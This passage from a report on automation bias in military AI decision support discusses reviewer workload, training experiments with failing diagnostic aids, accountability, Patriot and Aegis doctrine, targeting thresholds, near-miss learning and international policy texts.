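| Clips of vehicles the software did not flag | 2 on average | All |
| Label, confidence, sources and ages | 10 | All |
| Evidence for and against | 15 | All |
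| Specific reason for doubt | 20 | Doubtful or high-harm cases |
| Source outside the system | 120 | Doubtful or high-harm cases |
| Decision with a "hold" option | 5 | All |

An ordinary case takes 52 seconds longer than before, and a doubtful or high-harm one takes 192 seconds longer. If 30% of cases are doubtful or high-harm, the average time per recommendation rises by 94 seconds to 114 seconds. Four reviewers handling 60 recommendations an hour between them have four minutes for each, so they could manage this comfortably.

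The four reviewers could not complete every check in a surge. If 30 recommendations arrive in ten minutes, the reviewers have 40 minutes of working time between them. They need 36 minutes to take all 30 cases through the ordinary steps, which leaves four minutes, enough for only one of the nine longer checks. The other eight targets stay on hold until the surge ends or a commander accepts the risk of approving them without the longer check.

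In the running example, the analyst who notices people unloading sacks chooses "lorry", and the disagreement with the software triggers the longer check. An analyst who misses the sacks and chooses "launcher" might still find them in the column of contrary evidence, but only if the software or another person has recorded them. If the sacks are unrecorded, the evidence is recent, and few people seem to be at risk, the analyst could approve a strike on the lorry after 72 seconds.

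## Training, accountability and operating procedures

An analyst in a hurry can click through even a well-designed screen without taking in what it shows. How carefully they look depends partly on which of the software's mistakes they have already seen, what their superiors will ask about afterwards, and how many files they must finish in a shift.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

The simplest training is a warning that the aid can be wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether it helps to also let people experience a failure. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during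 practice.

In the test that followed, the aid worked nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in practice. When the aid next missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from their training. Such training lets students experience the first failure in a classroom. But the analysis covered only 23 students, so each percentage represents a handful of people.

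The training did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and her co-authors describe an earlier experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, with the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during practice later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

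People therefore seem to learn about the particular failure they have seen. Targeting staff who have practised on false "launcher" labels may still not suspect an outdated record that triggers no warning. Some Maven users reportedly did not suspect such a record. An exercise would need to include false labels, missed launchers and outdated records.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured commission errors directly, rather than how much people checked, in a similar simulator with 88 engineering students. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of those who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no significant difference. The effect therefore lasted through about two hours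 of good advice, but the early failure happened in the same session, and failures shown in a training course months earlier might have less effect.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 18 of 42 students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of the 18 had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading. Confirming that a trainee opened the drone video would not catch this failure, so an instructor should also ask what the video showed.

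These results show a reduction in errors, but two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. This is compatible with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In Skitka's comparison of students working alone and in pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

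Seeing failures can also make people too suspicious. In the 2012 experiment, trust fell sharply after the early failure and never caught up with the other group's. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reducing the share of wrong advice that staff follow from 20.4% to 4.5% would prevent about eight mistaken strikes. But if the same training led staff to reject an extra 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they would miss 19 genuine targets.

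Instructors cannot wait for an AI aid to make errors naturally during training. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a trainee who works through 50 cases has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors. Planting two errors in ten cases solves that problem but may teach the trainee that the aid fails a fifth of the time, so the instructor should also give the real error rate.

Trainees also need practice without the aid, because they can't check a label if they have forgotten how to read an image. In the 2012 paper, some students used an aid that both diagnosed faults and carried out repairs. When they returned to manual work, they were slightly worse than before at stabilising the system, but no worse at diagnosing faults. Students with simpler aids had become better at stabilising it. People may therefore be most likely to lose the skills for tasks that the software has taken over completely.

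### Does West Point's teaching explain its cadets' results?

West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools. Its cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think training is a likely reason, but say they cannot prove it.

One result counts against the simplest explanation, that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Once the statistical model accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither their AI background nor their accuracy in the practice rounds predicted whether they followed wrong advice. However, the background score is crude, and lessons could create a habit of checking advice without raising that score.

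The cadets also differed from the civilians in ways unrelated to their lessons on AI. They had been through basic training and could expect to use such systems in combat, which gave them a reason to take the task seriously. West Point could isolate the effect of the lessons by teaching them to a random half of one year's cadets first, then testing everyone before the other half took them.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

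Holding people accountable can reduce automation bias, depending on what they are accountable for. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Students held accountable for their response times or their tracking of a moving symbol did not show the same benefit.

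In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. This may be because the pilots already expected to answer for everything that happened in the cockpit.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable made them check more, since careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, and people who have just caught the automation's mistakes may be more willing to claim responsibility.

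If a superior asks only how many targets an analyst cleared, the analyst is accountable for speed. Asking which sources the analyst opened and what evidence they found against the label would be closer to the conditions that helped the students. If officers are blamed more for wrongly overruling the software than for wrongly following it, following it is safer for them, whatever the evidence about the target.

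Adding a second person is not a reliable remedy, since pairs of students in Skitka's study made as many errors as students working alone. A second analyst would probably help more if they recorded an answer before hearing the first analyst's and consulted a different source.

### How the Army and the Navy set reliance

Patriot and Aegis can both track aircraft and missiles, identify them and, in their most automatic modes, fire unless a person intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them to show how two services developed different habits in using similar systems.

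| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine preferred decisions by the crew |
| Identification | An automatic mode identifies each track | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Fixed drills and fast reactions | Warnings that identification equipment can fail |
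| Power to stop | A person can halt an automatic engagement | A person can halt an automatic engagement |

The last row is the same for both services, so the formal power to intervene cannot explain why their crews behaved differently. In some of the Patriot incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had misidentified. These commission errors occurred even though the procedure required a human decision.

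The Navy's scepticism about its equipment did not necessarily make crews cautious about firing. A training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty and advised getting other units to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply arrived, the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy.

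Part of the comparison relies on the false claim that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita make this claim, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use it to present the shootdown as algorithm aversion. The crew had no correct label from Aegis to reject, so the shootdown is poor evidence against the Navy's preference for human judgement.

The comparison also can't show which service had the safer procedures, because Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision, and there are no comparable figures for how often each system's crews made mistakes. A compromise would be to allow automatic fire against missiles but require a human decision for aircraft, but this would work only if another source confirmed the software's classification. The software had classified both of the aircraft that Patriot shot down as missiles,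 so the rule alone would not have protected them.

### Thresholds, caseloads and the power to stop

Commanders also influence reliance when they set how confident the software must be before staff may act on its recommendations. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They argue that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

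Suppose a headquarters lowers its threshold from 90% to 80%, which adds 500 names to a list. If the scores are accurate and the added names average 85%, about 75 of them are wrong. Reviewers may catch some of these, but the errors are on the list because of a command decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly argue that when staff trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants because they are following procedures, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with an individual's automation bias.

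A caseload limit sets how many recommendations a team may handle in an hour, based on how long a full check takes. If a team can fully check only 20 an hour, a commander who wants 60 has to find more reviewers or openly suspend the limit, rather than leave staff to shorten each check. None of the experiments described here tested such a limit, so its benefits are only an inference.

Procedures also need to make clear who can stop an engagement. In commercial aviation, Airbus aircraft prevent pilots from making some dangerous manoeuvres, while Boeing aircraft generally warn pilots but let them override the warning. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita judge that either approach can work if design and training apply it consistently. A targeting cell might allow any reviewer to put a planned strike on hold but only a named commander to lift the hold. During a missile attack, an air-defence crew might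 instead need to keep firing unless someone has specific evidence of a friendly aircraft.

Staff also need to know when an update changes what the software does. Boeing did a poor job of telling pilots about the new flight-control software in the 737 MAX. Tesla's December 2023 recall of two million cars added warnings to its driver-assistance software, but drivers got an optional written summary and no training. A military unit could require operators to requalify after a major update.

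### Learning from near misses

In targeting, a near miss is a wrong recommendation that someone catches before the strike. Near misses give staff feedback that strikes often don't. If reviewers catch a share *d* of errors, there are *d* / (1 − *d*) near misses for every error that gets through. That is one near miss per mistaken approval if reviewers catch 50% of errors, and nine if they catch 90%. A unit that investigates only after disasters would ignore most of the evidence about how its software fails.

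The Berlin experiments suggest that a written summary of each near miss would help less than letting other analysts work through the case. An instructor could give them the original image and label, without revealing that the label was wrong, and see who notices. The exercise should also include correct recommendations that someone rejected, because otherwise analysts will learn only to be suspicious of the system.

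Near misses are useful only if the findings reach operators, which did not happen with Patriot's pre-war tests.

### What policies require

Governments have accepted that automation bias is a problem but have said little about how to control it. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the non-binding 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The passage that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote says states should train people who use or approve military AI to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems and reduce the risk of automation bias.

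A provisional May 2025 text by a UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. But the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, and the UN text might not either, since its subject is autonomous weapons.

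The Declaration's wording covers decision support but leaves unclear how well users must understand a system. The students in the 2012 paper's first experiment had passed a test on handling faults and been explicitly told to check the aid's diagnoses, yet 18 of 42 accepted the first wrong diagnosis. An armed force could give its analysts similar training and claim that they sufficiently understood the system. The quoted provisions also include no minimum decision time, maximum caseload or requirement to retrain users after an update.

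A stricter policy could require units to show how many planted errors their staff catch, but this would take a lot of testing. A unit that catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row. Because people learn about each kind of failure separately, the test would need 59 each of false labels, missed launchers and outdated records. It would also have to include many correct recommendations, because otherwise a unit could pass by rejecting everything.
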